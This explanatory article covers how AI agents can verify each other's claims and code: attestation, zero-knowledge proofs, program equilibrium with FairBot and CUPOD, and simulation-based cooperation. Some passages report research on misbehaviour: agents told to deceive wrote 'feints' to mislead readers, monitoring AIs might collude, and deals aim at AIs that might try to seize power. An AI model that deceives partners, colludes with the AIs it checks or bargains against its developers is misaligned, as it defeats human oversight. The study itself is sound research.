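Proving that something did not happen is harder than proving that it did. One payment is enough to show that the company bought hydrogen, but a bank account with no payments for coke can't show that it bought none, because it may have a second account. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this unequal burden of proof among the challenges of checking agreements about AI.

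The Hanoi agent could use the same method to prove that its owner paid a licensed inspector and that the inspector then sent an email from the inspection firm's address. Suppose a smart contract releases the two reports only when both sides have supplied such proof, so an agent that can't supply it gets no report from the other side. Let *c* be the cost of producing the proof and *k* the total cost of the cheapest deception that would pass, both in thousands of dollars. An honest agent spends 1 + *c* and a cheating one spends *k*, so honesty is cheaper when *k* > 1 + *c*. Taking part honestly is worthwhile only if *c* is below 2, since the other side's report is worth 3.

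If a proof costs $200, a deception must cost more than $1,200. But a friendly inspector might write a report without leaving the office and secretly return $900 of a $1,000 fee. The deception would then cost $300, and every signature would be genuine. The method works best where each genuine record is expensive to obtain without doing the work. CCTI plans to use game theory to study this trade-off and help agents decide which further evidence is worth its cost.

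### Which model is running

The Lisbon agent may also want to know what program it is dealing with, perhaps because it trusts one model more than another. Hardware attestation is a way to find out:

1. The chip's manufacturer gives each chip a private key and publishes what others need to check its signatures.
2. The chip loads a program into a sealed area of memory and computes its fingerprint, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character of the program.
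3. The Lisbon agent sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs this number together with the fingerprint.
4. The Lisbon agent checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of programs it accepts.

A valid attestation shows that the program was running on that chip at that moment. To rely on it, the Lisbon agent must trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the chip's key. The second assumption is harder to accept when the Hanoi furniture maker owns the machine and can take it apart.

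A more basic obstacle is that most current agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini, whose developers keep the models' parameters secret. The Hanoi furniture maker doesn't have the model, so the company that runs the model would have to provide the attestation. A secret model's fingerprint also means little to an outsider unless someone trustworthy confirms which model it belongs to.

Sun and colleagues warn about relying on a mediator to confirm a model's parameters. An owner who wants to keep the parameters private may ask a mediator to vouch for them, but a dishonest owner may bribe the mediator to vouch for the wrong ones. The other agents never see the parameters, so they can't show that the mediator lied.

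A zero-knowledge proof could replace both the chip and the mediator by showing that a model with a certain fingerprint produced a certain answer, but it requires a lot of computation. According to Sun and colleagues, such proofs were feasible in 2023 for neural networks the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but running the networks with proofs took 10 to 20 times as long on an ordinary processor.

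Even a perfect identification of the model isn't enough to predict what the agent will do, because that also depends on its instructions. The same model can be told to "report honestly" or to "report honestly unless the other side can't tell." The attestation would have to cover the instructions too, but a furniture maker's instructions to its purchasing agent probably include the highest price it will pay, which it wouldn't want sellers to see.

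### What is running and what is planned

Agents can already make payments and sign records. The systems meant to help them check a stranger's claims are mostly still research projects.

| Tool or project | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| x402 payments | Running |
| ERC-8004 registers of agents | Running, with mostly unreliable ratings |
| Action State's signed records | Released in October |
| CCTI's proofs about companies and products | Research under way, announced in October |
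| Scaling Trust Arena | Planned |

x402 settles whether a payment went through, but not whether the buyer got what it paid for.

The largest public effort listed here is Scaling Trust, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) with a budget of nearly £50 million. ARIA's *Scaling Trust programme thesis* favours programmable cryptography and secure hardware. Its *Funded projects* page lists seven projects on tools, all marked active. One embeds watermarks in robots' movements so that others can check which program is controlling them, and another supplies data from automated manufacturing. Two other teams work on theory, including "self-proving" models that would learn to give a checkable proof with each answer.

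ARIA wants to test these tools in the Arena, where teams of agents will compete under attack for a prize pool of several million pounds. In spring 2026 it was still looking for a partner to help design the Arena. The contract, advertised in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, was worth up to £10 million over three years, and bids closed on 14 April. ARIA still describes the competition as a future event.

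CCTI has £2.4 million from the same programme. Its founders have shown how a data centre could prove to each customer the carbon emissions from that customer's computing, though their method counted only emissions from electricity, not from making the hardware. CCTI calls it a "hypothesis" that such proofs would let agents reach agreements they otherwise couldn't, and it plans to test this with prototypes built on language models.

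### Whether the code on display is the code that will act

Suppose the Hanoi agent offers to show its entire program, instructions included, and the Lisbon agent reads it and finds that it would do honest work. The Hanoi furniture maker could still be using a different program. As DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) point out in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, an agent that shares its code must also demonstrate that the code governs its behaviour.

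A signature on the code doesn't help, because an owner can sign a false statement. Giving the Lisbon agent a copy to examine doesn't help either, because the copy may be fake. Access to the machine running the other agent is better evidence, but modified copies may be running elsewhere. A neutral company could host both agents and confirm what each is running, but both sides would have to trust that company. Future AI systems may find better solutions, but they may also get better at producing convincing fakes, and it is hard to say which ability will improve faster.

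Attestation can solve part of the problem if the program creates a new private key inside the sealed memory. The chip then signs the matching public key along with the program's fingerprint, and the Lisbon agent accepts only messages signed with the new key. As long as the chip is secure, any message it accepts must have come from the program it read. If keeping the agreement only requires sending such a message, for example one that releases a deposit, then the Lisbon agent has read the program that will carry out the agreement or break it.

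Investigating a supplier takes more than sending a message, because the program needs information to work from. The Hanoi furniture maker could run the honest program exactly as promised but feed it invented notes from a visit to the supplier. The Lisbon agent would have checked the right program and still received a worthless report, because it couldn't check the notes.

### When humans control what an AI sees

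The same weakness matters when an AI has to decide whether to believe people. Some researchers propose that developers make deals with AI systems whose aims differ from their own, for example by promising a later reward for honest work now. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* explains that an AI capable enough to attempt to seize power, but not certain to succeed, might cooperate if offered a deal.

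An AI has little reason to believe a promise made to it. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* notes that people routinely lie to AI systems to test how they behave, and that developers largely control what the systems see and believe. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* makes the same point about the AI's vulnerable position.

Suppose a developer presents 99 fictional offers in tests for every genuine one, and an AI can't tell them apart. Even if the developer always honours genuine offers, the AI should give a promise a 1% chance of being kept. If the AI has to give up something it values at 1 to work honestly, the deal is worth taking only if it values the promised reward at more than 100. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* concludes more generally that people would need to offer more generous terms to make up for the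 AI's doubts.

The AI needs evidence that would be missing if the offer were false. More eloquent wording wouldn't help, because the developer could use the same words in a test. A developer could reserve a signing key for genuine offers and promise never to use it in a test. But the AI has to learn the correct public key from somewhere, and a developer that controls its training and inputs could give it the wrong one. An AI in a sealed test environment has almost nothing independent to check. One that works freely on the internet is harder to fool, because the developer would have to fake every source it might consult.

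A policy of honesty would also restrict developers, who use deception to test how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching. They would have to give up some of these tests or mark certain communications as always true. A good reputation may not be enough when much is at stake. A reader who commented on *Being honest with AIs* would not lend even trusted people a million dollars on good faith alone, and wanted "a contract with real bite". The reader thought a loud public promise would help somewhat, since breaking it would damage the developer's reputation.

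*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) suggests using legal contracts to make promises binding. One objection raised against this is that it invites blackmail, since whatever makes promises binding can make threats binding too. Courts are also slow, and an AI that expects the world to change greatly within a few years may not care about a judgment that arrives afterwards.

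*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests avoiding long-term promises where possible and choosing deals that both sides can complete and verify soon. The AI then depends less on the developer's future conduct, but it would still need to confirm that it had received the reward, possibly through a channel the developer controls. The developer, likewise, may be unable to tell whether the AI did its best.

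### Revealing a secret only to a partner who will keep the deal

Many checks reveal so much that even honest agents do not welcome them. *Verification for International AI Governance* lists this tension between transparency and security among the challenges of checking agreements. DiGiovanni and Clifton ask what agents could achieve if each could make its disclosures depend on how the other is committed to behave.

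A dispute between two countries over territory illustrates the problem. Country 1 offers a way to divide the territory, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. It could send inspectors to find out, but they would also discover country 2's weak point, which country 1 could then attack by surprise.

An example shows why this leads to war. Suppose the territory is worth 1 and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 wins with probability 0.2 if it is weak and 0.6 if it is strong, so it expects 0.1 or 0.5 from fighting and accepts any offer at least that good. Country 1 believes there is a 1/4 chance that country 2 is strong. If country 1 offers 0.5, it guarantees peace and keeps 0.5. If it offers 0.1, it keeps 0.9 when country 2 is weak and expects 0.3 from war when country 2 is strong, for an average of 0.75. Country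 1 therefore makes the low offer, and a strong country 2 fights.

If country 2 is strong, admitting inspectors would not prevent the war. Country 1 would raise its offer to 0.5, which is no more than country 2 expects from fighting, and would then attack the weak point. Both countries would do better than in a war if they agreed to give country 2 a share of 0.55 and country 1 a share of 0.45, and country 1 did not launch the surprise attack.

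DiGiovanni and Clifton let each side hand its decisions to a *commitment device*, such as a program, that can respond to the other side's device. In the two-country case, each device follows these rules:

- If the other side's device is the agreed one, reveal my private information to it and carry out my part of the agreement.
- If it is any other device, reveal nothing to it and punish the other side.

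Country 1 learns country 2's strength and weak point only if it has already bound itself not to attack. If it submits a different device, it learns nothing and faces the punishment. A cheat must not learn this information, because the punishment may work only while the cheat is uncertain about country 2.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that suitable devices make any outcome an equilibrium if it is feasible and gives each player, knowing only its own private information, at least what it could expect if the others did their best to punish it. They also prove the converse, that every equilibrium of these games has those two properties. The reachable outcomes include efficient ones, in which no player could gain without another losing.

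Efficient outcomes are often impossible without such devices. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that a buyer and a seller who each keep their own valuation secret can't in general be sure of making every trade that would benefit both. Ordinary agreements are limited because they must leave people no reason to lie about their private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop this requirement because they assume that any disclosure is verifiably true.

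Simpler tools are sometimes enough. If country 2 could prove its strength without revealing its weak point, as a zero-knowledge proof might allow, it could safely give country 1 enough information to make an acceptable offer. But DiGiovanni and Clifton also discuss cases in which revealing only part of the information is not enough.

Real agents are far from meeting the theorem's assumptions. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the necessary transparency and ability to commit. A neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, so agents from different developers may not understand each other's devices unless the developers coordinate. The theorem's devices recognise only exact matches, although DiGiovanni and Clifton construct more flexible programs that come close to the same result.

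An agent that shows its code can reveal private information, since the other side may read it there. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for strategy separate from the code that holds secrets. They also suggest a sealed computing environment in which copies of the two agents inspect each other completely. The copies can report only what the devices decide and what they agree to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything that the other agent's device refused to disclose, the environment deletes its contents. This protects the secrets without a mediator, but it works only if the copies are genuine.

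## Agents that read each other's programs

Suppose the Lisbon and Hanoi agents can read each other's complete programs, and each can be sure that the program it reads is the one that will run. Each furniture maker then chooses a program, which reads the other side's program before deciding whether to cooperate or defect. This is enough to make cooperation stable in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, without a court, a mediator or any future business.

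Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) builds on John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which two players choose programs. Neither player could earn more by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

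The simplest cooperative program, which researchers call CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It can receive its own code as an input or use a standard programming trick to reproduce it.

If both furniture makers submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If the Lisbon furniture maker submits any other program, the two texts no longer match, so the Hanoi agent defects. The Lisbon furniture maker then gets 0 if the new program defects and −1 if it cooperates, both worse than 2. The same is true for the Hanoi furniture maker, so the two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium. For an owner choosing between CliqueBot and a program that defects, the dependence gap is 1, the largest it can be.

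But CliqueBot is fragile. If the Lisbon furniture maker adds the comment "checked on Monday" (a note in the code that the computer ignores) to its copy, the texts differ and both agents defect. As Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, they also defect if one owner writes the program in C++ and the other in Python. In a large market with five equally common versions of CliqueBot, an agent would meet its own version one time in five and average 0.4 per deal instead of 2.

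A program could instead carry a list of approved texts and cooperate with any program whose text is on it. But somebody would have to compile the list in advance, and every program on it would have to accept the others.

### Cooperating when there is a proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied FairBot, a program that responds to what its partner does rather than how its partner's code is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. The proofs start from fixed axioms, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. A program's text can be encoded as a number, so a claim about what the program does becomes a claim about numbers.

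FairBot easily finds a proof that a program that always cooperates will cooperate. It finds no such proof for a program that always defects, because the claim would be false. The hard case is FairBot against another FairBot. The Lisbon FairBot needs a proof that the Hanoi FairBot will cooperate, but the Hanoi FairBot will cooperate only if it finds a proof that the Lisbon FairBot will. Neither program has an instruction to go first, so it seems that both searches must fail and both agents must defect.

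Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the program would do, and all of them got it wrong at first. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% expected the search to fail and the program to defect.

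Two FairBots cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that, for any statement C, if the axioms prove "if C is provable, then C is true", they also prove C. Consistent axioms can therefore meet this condition only for statements they can prove. If they met it for a false statement such as 1 = 2, they would also prove that 1 = 2. This is surprising because the condition looks harmless, and one might expect good axioms to meet it for every statement.

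For two FairBots, the argument runs as follows:

1. Construct a sentence S that says, "If this sentence is provable, then both FairBots cooperate." Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves.
2. Suppose that S is provable. The axioms can then also prove that S is provable, since checking a proof is a routine calculation. Combining S with the fact that S is provable gives a proof that both FairBots cooperate.
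3. Each FairBot finds this proof and, following its code, cooperates.
4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if S is provable, both FairBots cooperate. This is exactly what S says, so those steps amount to a proof of S.
5. S is therefore provable, and both FairBots cooperate. The argument uses only the axioms and the code of the two programs, so the FairBots can find it in their own searches.

Neither program has to go first, because a single proof covers both of them. Each program's choice depends on the other's, and this leads to cooperation because FairBot acts on proofs of cooperation, so a proof that both programs cooperate causes them to do so. FairBot does not act on proofs of defection in this way.

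Barasz and colleagues also give a version of the argument for two separately written FairBots, which can use different programming languages and even somewhat different axioms. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) extends this to four quite different designs: FairBot; a program that looks only for a proof that its own cooperation would imply its partner's; PrudentBot, which adds a further test to FairBot's; and a program that simulates its partner. With suitable settings, any two of these cooperate and form a program equilibrium, but CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

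### Why nobody can exploit FairBot

A proof system is sound if it proves only true statements. FairBot cooperates only after proving that its partner will cooperate, so if its proof system is sound, the partner really does cooperate. FairBot therefore never gets −1.

This also explains why two FairBots are in equilibrium. An owner facing FairBot can get 2 from mutual cooperation, 0 from mutual defection, or −1 by cooperating in a way that FairBot can't prove. The owner can never get 3, so 2 is the best possible payoff. The guarantee requires a correct proof checker. If the checker accepted even one false proof, a defector could use it to get 3.

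### A limit on the length of proofs

There are infinitely many possible proofs, so the FairBot described so far might never finish its search. Critch's version checks only proofs of up to *k* characters and defects if none of them shows that the other program will cooperate. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two such FairBots cooperate whenever *k* is large enough. The result also covers programs with different code, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will.

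If *k* is too small, the programs can't prove even obvious facts. Critch and colleagues note that 10 characters are too few to prove that an always-defecting program defects, while a billion would be ample. Proving that two FairBots cooperate is harder, and mathematicians don't know how large *k* must be to do it. Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026) lists finding an explicit number as an open problem.

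Searching for a proof is also slow, because the time needed to try every string in alphabetical order grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters. Checking a proof that someone else has found is much faster. Critch and colleagues note that both programs would finish in a tiny fraction of a second if the search happened to try the right proof first. The Hanoi agent could therefore send a proof of its cooperation along with its code.

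FairBot thus favors partners whose cooperation is easy to verify. If a program would cooperate but its code is too complicated for a short proof, FairBot defects and the program gets a payoff of −1.

### When near-mirror images meet

Critch and colleagues also examined a near-opposite of FairBot called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It searches for a proof that its partner will defect, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Two CUPODs with a large enough limit defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than FairBot because it cooperates by default and never exploits anyone. Löb's theorem leads to defection here because a proof that both will defect causes both to defect.

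Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot would exploit CUPOD but could not prove it. If the two programs were mirror images, they would have to make opposite choices. Since no program can exploit FairBot, FairBot would defect and CUPOD would cooperate. This argument is not a proof because the proof checker might treat "cooperate" and "defect" differently, so one program's search for a proof could succeed while the other's failed.

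Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled the question for a proof system in which the names of the two actions are interchangeable. If both programs have the same limit, the result follows in four steps:

1. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a valid proof produces another valid proof of the same length.
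2. FairBot searches for a proof that CUPOD will cooperate, and CUPOD searches for a proof that FairBot will defect. The swap turns each program into the other and each of these claims into the other. So either both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect. But FairBot would have proved that CUPOD cooperates, which is impossible in a sound system.
4. Both searches therefore fail. FairBot falls back on defecting and CUPOD on cooperating.

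FairBot defects and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates and gets −1, however large their shared limit is. No proof within the limit shows that CUPOD cooperates or that FairBot defects, although both are true. An agent that distrusts partners it can't analyse can therefore exploit one that trusts them. Owners who plan to reveal their agents' code should program them to require evidence of cooperation, as FairBot does.

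Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, using about 159,000 lines of code, most of them written by Claude models. Critch and colleagues had assumed that confirming a proof inside the system takes an amount of text proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved a much looser limit, a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that it is enough for two FairBots to cooperate.

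They also found an error in the 2022 paper, so even specialists can misjudge what a program of a few lines will do. The program in question defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my partner will defect". Critch and colleagues had written that it cooperates with a partner that always cooperates. But if the program found a proof of that statement, it would defect, and the statement would be true because the program didn't cooperate. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so with a large enough limit the program defects against everyone.

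### What remains undecided about proof lengths

Some outcomes depend on whether a program can prove that another program's search will fail. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a program that searches for a proof that its partner is CUPOD, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. The search fails against FairBot, so the program cooperates. But to cooperate in return, FairBot needs a proof that the search fails, and that proof must fit within the same limit *k*.

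Proving that a search fails can take more text than the search covers. For this pair, a proof short enough for FairBot to find would also give a proof of about *k* characters that the axioms lead to no contradiction within about *k* characters. Logicians don't know whether such a short proof exists. If it turns out that FairBot's proof fits, both programs cooperate. Otherwise, FairBot defects while its partner cooperates.

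The same question affects PrudentBot, which some owners might prefer to FairBot. FairBot cooperates with programs that always cooperate and gets 2, when it could get 3 by defecting. PrudentBot adds a second test, cooperating only if it can also prove that its partner would defect against a program that always defects. Barasz and colleagues showed that with no limit on proofs, and slightly stronger axioms for the second test, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but exploits programs that always cooperate.

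Duclaux and colleagues built a version of PrudentBot with a proof limit. Two copies of it cooperate if the necessary proofs of failure fit within the limit, and defect if they don't. Until logicians settle whether the proofs fit, an owner can't be sure that PrudentBot would cooperate even with a copy of itself.

### Many equilibria to choose from

Reading each other's programs makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) recounts Tennenholtz's proof that programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than it could secure if the other did its worst. In the furniture trade, each player can secure only 0.

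For example, the two programs could have the Lisbon agent always do its work and the Hanoi agent do so only 60% of the time. Lisbon would average 3 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.8 and Hanoi 3 − 0.6 = 2.4. If the Lisbon furniture maker submitted any other program, the Hanoi program would defect, leaving Lisbon with at most 0. Lisbon would therefore accept this unequal arrangement but prefer the reverse. If each furniture maker submits a program that cooperates only under the arrangement that furniture maker likes best, both may end up with 0.

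Programs can include rules for renegotiating a bad outcome. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers players who must also agree on a method for selecting one outcome when their rules allow several. The players still disagree about who gets more, but the paper proves that choosing the method need not add a new conflict, because they can reach all the same outcomes by adjusting their renegotiation rules.

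If the owners only want ordinary mutual cooperation, Oesterheld's result makes the choice easier, since they can pick different programs from the compatible four. There is also some evidence that competition favours cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues studied eight programs using the same payoffs as the furniture trade. The equilibria formed three groups:

- full cooperation, with a payoff of 2 for each player
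- full defection, with a payoff of 0
- a random mixture of programs that led to mutual cooperation 61% of the time and an average payoff of 1.5.

FairBot was the only program that appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread, and every random starting mixture they tried ended in full cooperation. When they added two more programs to the set, 97.5% of starting mixtures did. These simulations cover a few hand-picked programs and a long process of selection, which two furniture makers that meet once do not go through.

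Cooperation between programs is also not always good for people. Duclaux and colleagues study it partly because when developers have AI systems check one another, the systems might collude instead.

### Language models as readers and writers of programs

People have struggled to write programs that analyse each other. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which each program received its opponent's code. Analysing that code proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it.

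Language models may do better because they can read unfamiliar code without a formal proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested this in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* with 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the program to check the prediction.

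Names such as "TitForTat" could reveal the answer, so the models also saw two disguised versions of the code. One had no comments and used neutral names for the strategies. The other also had meaningless strings in place of function and variable names. The table shows the accuracy of some of the models.

| Model | Original code | Neutral strategy names | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
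| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, told to reason step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), told to reason step by step | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The best models lost little accuracy without the names, so they were mostly following the logic of the code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. Step-by-step reasoning helped a great deal, raising Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code from 40.2% to 79.7%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much better at programming.

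An accuracy of 88% could be enough to support cooperation. Suppose the Hanoi agent reads the Lisbon agent's program, predicts correctly 88% of the time whether it will cooperate, and cooperates only when it predicts cooperation. The Hanoi agent then cooperates with probability 0.88 if the Lisbon program cooperates and 0.12 if it defects. The dependence gap is 0.76, well above the threshold of 1/3. By the same calculation, any accuracy above two thirds would be enough.

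However, this assumes that errors are equally likely for both kinds of program and that nobody writes code to mislead the reader. The programs in the test came from a public library, and their authors weren't trying to fool a language model. The question was also simpler than the one the Hanoi agent faces, because the partner in the test always cooperated and didn't react to the code.

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. In each stage, both agents submitted a program that could read the other's code, and the two programs played ten rounds of a game. Before writing its next program, each agent could study its opponent's previous one. The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins and each loses points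 when the other takes a coin of its colour.

The researchers gave the agents one of three goals: maximise their score, maximise it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or maximise it using deception where it helped. Another model, GPT-4o, then classified the strategies in the programs.

- Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponents' tactics, and sometimes copied their opponents' ideas.
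- Deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation. They were also the only ones that regularly wrote feints, meaning code designed mainly to mislead a reader.
- Agents that simply maximised their score mixed defence with exploitation.

Deceptive agents took some points from cooperative ones, but they didn't do much better than their opponents overall. In simulations where the more successful types spread, a population of cooperative agents was stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, the pure score-maximisers took over.

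This is only weak evidence that reading code produces cooperation. Each program played ten rounds, so it could punish a defection later in the same game. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. Much of the cooperation therefore probably came from repeated play. A single-round game would be a better test of program equilibrium.

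### From short programs to neural networks

A language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, are also stored in a file, so two agents could compare theirs just as CliqueBot compares code. The comparison would have to cover their instructions and tools too, so the furniture makers' agents would fail it. Even a perfect match would show only that the agents are copies. CliqueBot's code contains a rule to cooperate with copies, but nobody can find such a rule by reading a model's weights.

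Proving how a large network will behave is much harder than comparing files. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes weights as opaque to other agents and notes that different weights can represent the same behaviour. It also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will cooperate. But that theorem applies to ordinary code too, and it doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs such as FairBot. The main problem with neural networks is their size and lack of readable structure. A proof that the Hanoi agent will do honest work would have to cover every message, web page and tool result it might receive.

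The proof could establish a probability of cooperation instead of certainty. Critch and colleagues describe a version of FairBot that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its partner cooperates with at least that probability. The probability that two such programs both cooperate is at least 2*q* − 1, which is 0.8 when *q* is 0.9. But each program still needs a proof about the other's probabilities, and nobody can yet produce one for a large language model's choices in a negotiation.

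Critch and colleagues suggest that similar results might hold for agents that form beliefs in other ways, such as through machine learning. These agents would need to be able to reason about how they and others form beliefs, and about how much effort this takes. Critch and colleagues expect very general reasoners to have these abilities, but their theorems cover only programs that search for proofs. Duclaux and colleagues hope that research into the internal workings of neural networks will identify parts that other agents can reason about.

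### Handing the decision to a short program

Even if nobody can analyse an agent, it can delegate a decision to a program simple enough for everyone to analyse. The Lisbon and Hanoi agents could negotiate as language models and then each submit ten lines of code to make the final choice. Neither side would need to understand the other's weights or see its confidential instructions, provided neither agent could override its program afterwards. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner favour code because others can inspect it, test it and sometimes formally verify it.

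Language models can also adapt such programs to their partners. Lin and colleagues had models repeatedly rewrite their code in response to another player's code, using the game's payoffs and software tests as feedback. The method worked in several simple coordination games and in a game where players gather food together on a grid.

Delegation also makes CliqueBot more practical. Agents that can talk beforehand can agree on one exact file and both submit it, so different comments or programming languages are no longer a problem. A trade association could publish a standard file. Comparing two files takes almost no time, whereas searching for a proof may be infeasible. Proof-based programs are more useful when agents haven't agreed on a file in advance or have good reasons to use different ones.

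However, a short program can't check whether a report is honest. In the furniture trade, two such programs could only ensure that neither side receives a report without sending one.

The program could ask a language model to judge whether a report looks honest, but its decision would then depend on the model, which is as hard to analyse as before. The same problem arises in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, where players write their strategies in ordinary prose and a language model interprets them. Prose can express conditions that are hard to put into code, such as "cooperate with anyone who has made an honest effort", but a partner that reads the strategy must still predict how the model will apply it.

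## Agents that simulate each other

Nobody can yet prove how a large language model will act in a negotiation, but anyone with a working copy can run it to find out. If the Hanoi agent has a copy of the Lisbon agent, it could put the copy in the same situation, watch what it does and then make the same choice. Unlike a proof search, this works even if nobody understands how the program works internally.

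Simulation is simplest when only one side does it. Suppose the Lisbon furniture maker knows that the Hanoi agent will run a copy of the Lisbon program and imitate the result. A Lisbon program that cooperates then gets 2, and one that defects gets 0, so Lisbon does best to cooperate. But if both furniture makers submit an imitator, the Lisbon program runs the Hanoi program, which runs the Lisbon program, and so on, so neither reaches a decision.

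### Stopping the regress

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a little randomness. The program has two steps:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate at once without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, simulate the other program playing against this one, and do whatever it does.

Suppose both furniture makers submit this program with ε set to 0.1. One run of the Lisbon program might go like this:

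1. The Lisbon program draws a random number that tells it to simulate, so it starts a copy of the Hanoi program.
2. The Hanoi copy also draws "simulate" and starts a copy of the Lisbon program.
3. The Lisbon copy draws "cooperate at once" and cooperates.
4. The Hanoi copy imitates the Lisbon copy, the real Lisbon program imitates the Hanoi copy, and Lisbon does its work.

The real Hanoi program also runs its own chain of simulations, which may be longer or shorter. Every chain eventually reaches a program that cooperates immediately, and each program above it copies that choice.

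A chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, which is 9 when ε is 0.1 and 99 when it is 0.01. When ε is 0.1, about one chain in 200 has at least 50 simulations. Filan (2026) called this back-and-forth wasteful when interviewing Oesterheld for the podcast episode *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Oesterheld replied that a program could check whether its partner has the same design. If it does, the answer is always "cooperate", and the program need not run the chain.

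The program resembles tit for tat, except that it responds to its partner's move in the simulation instead of the partner's move in a previous round. Oesterheld showed that the same method can turn other strategies for repeated games into programs for a single round, as long as those strategies react only to the partner's latest move.

### How often the program can skip the simulation

A larger ε makes the chains shorter but gives more away to defectors. If the other program cooperates with probability *c*, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*c*. The other side's average payoff is therefore

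3[ε + (1 − ε)*c*] − *c* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*c*.

When ε is below 2/3, this rises with *c*, so always cooperating is the best reply. The dependence gap gives the same limit. The program cooperates with probability 1 if its partner cooperates and with probability ε if its partner defects, so the gap is 1 − ε, which exceeds 1/3 when ε is below 2/3. At exactly 2/3, cooperating and defecting give the same payoff.

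| ε | Average number of simulations | Payoff of a program that always defects | Payoff of Oesterheld's program against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.1 | −0.7 |

In the last row, defecting yields more than the 2 available from cooperation. In the other rows, the program loses a little to defectors, whereas the proof-based FairBot loses nothing. The two sides don't need the same ε. Oesterheld noted in 2022 that one of them can even set it to zero if the other doesn't.

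Like FairBot, Oesterheld's program cooperates even with partners that would cooperate whatever it did. Filan found this "pretty sad", but Oesterheld wasn't sure that it was a mistake. A partner's owner might choose at random from a series of programs, in which the first always cooperates and each later one cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the one before it. A program that exploits the first would then lose the cooperation of the second.

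### More players and other games

In a deal among three agents, each would have to simulate the other two, and each of those copies would simulate two more. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that when ε is 0.1, this process has at most a one in nine chance of ever stopping.

The improved program randomly chooses the length of the chain before it simulates anything. It then controls the random numbers that the simulated programs receive, so that each has a shorter chain than the program running it and the simulations eventually end. This also lets a program consider a whole history of simulated moves, not only the latest one. The number of simulations can still grow very large, but most are duplicates, and a program that stores its results finishes in a reasonable time on average.

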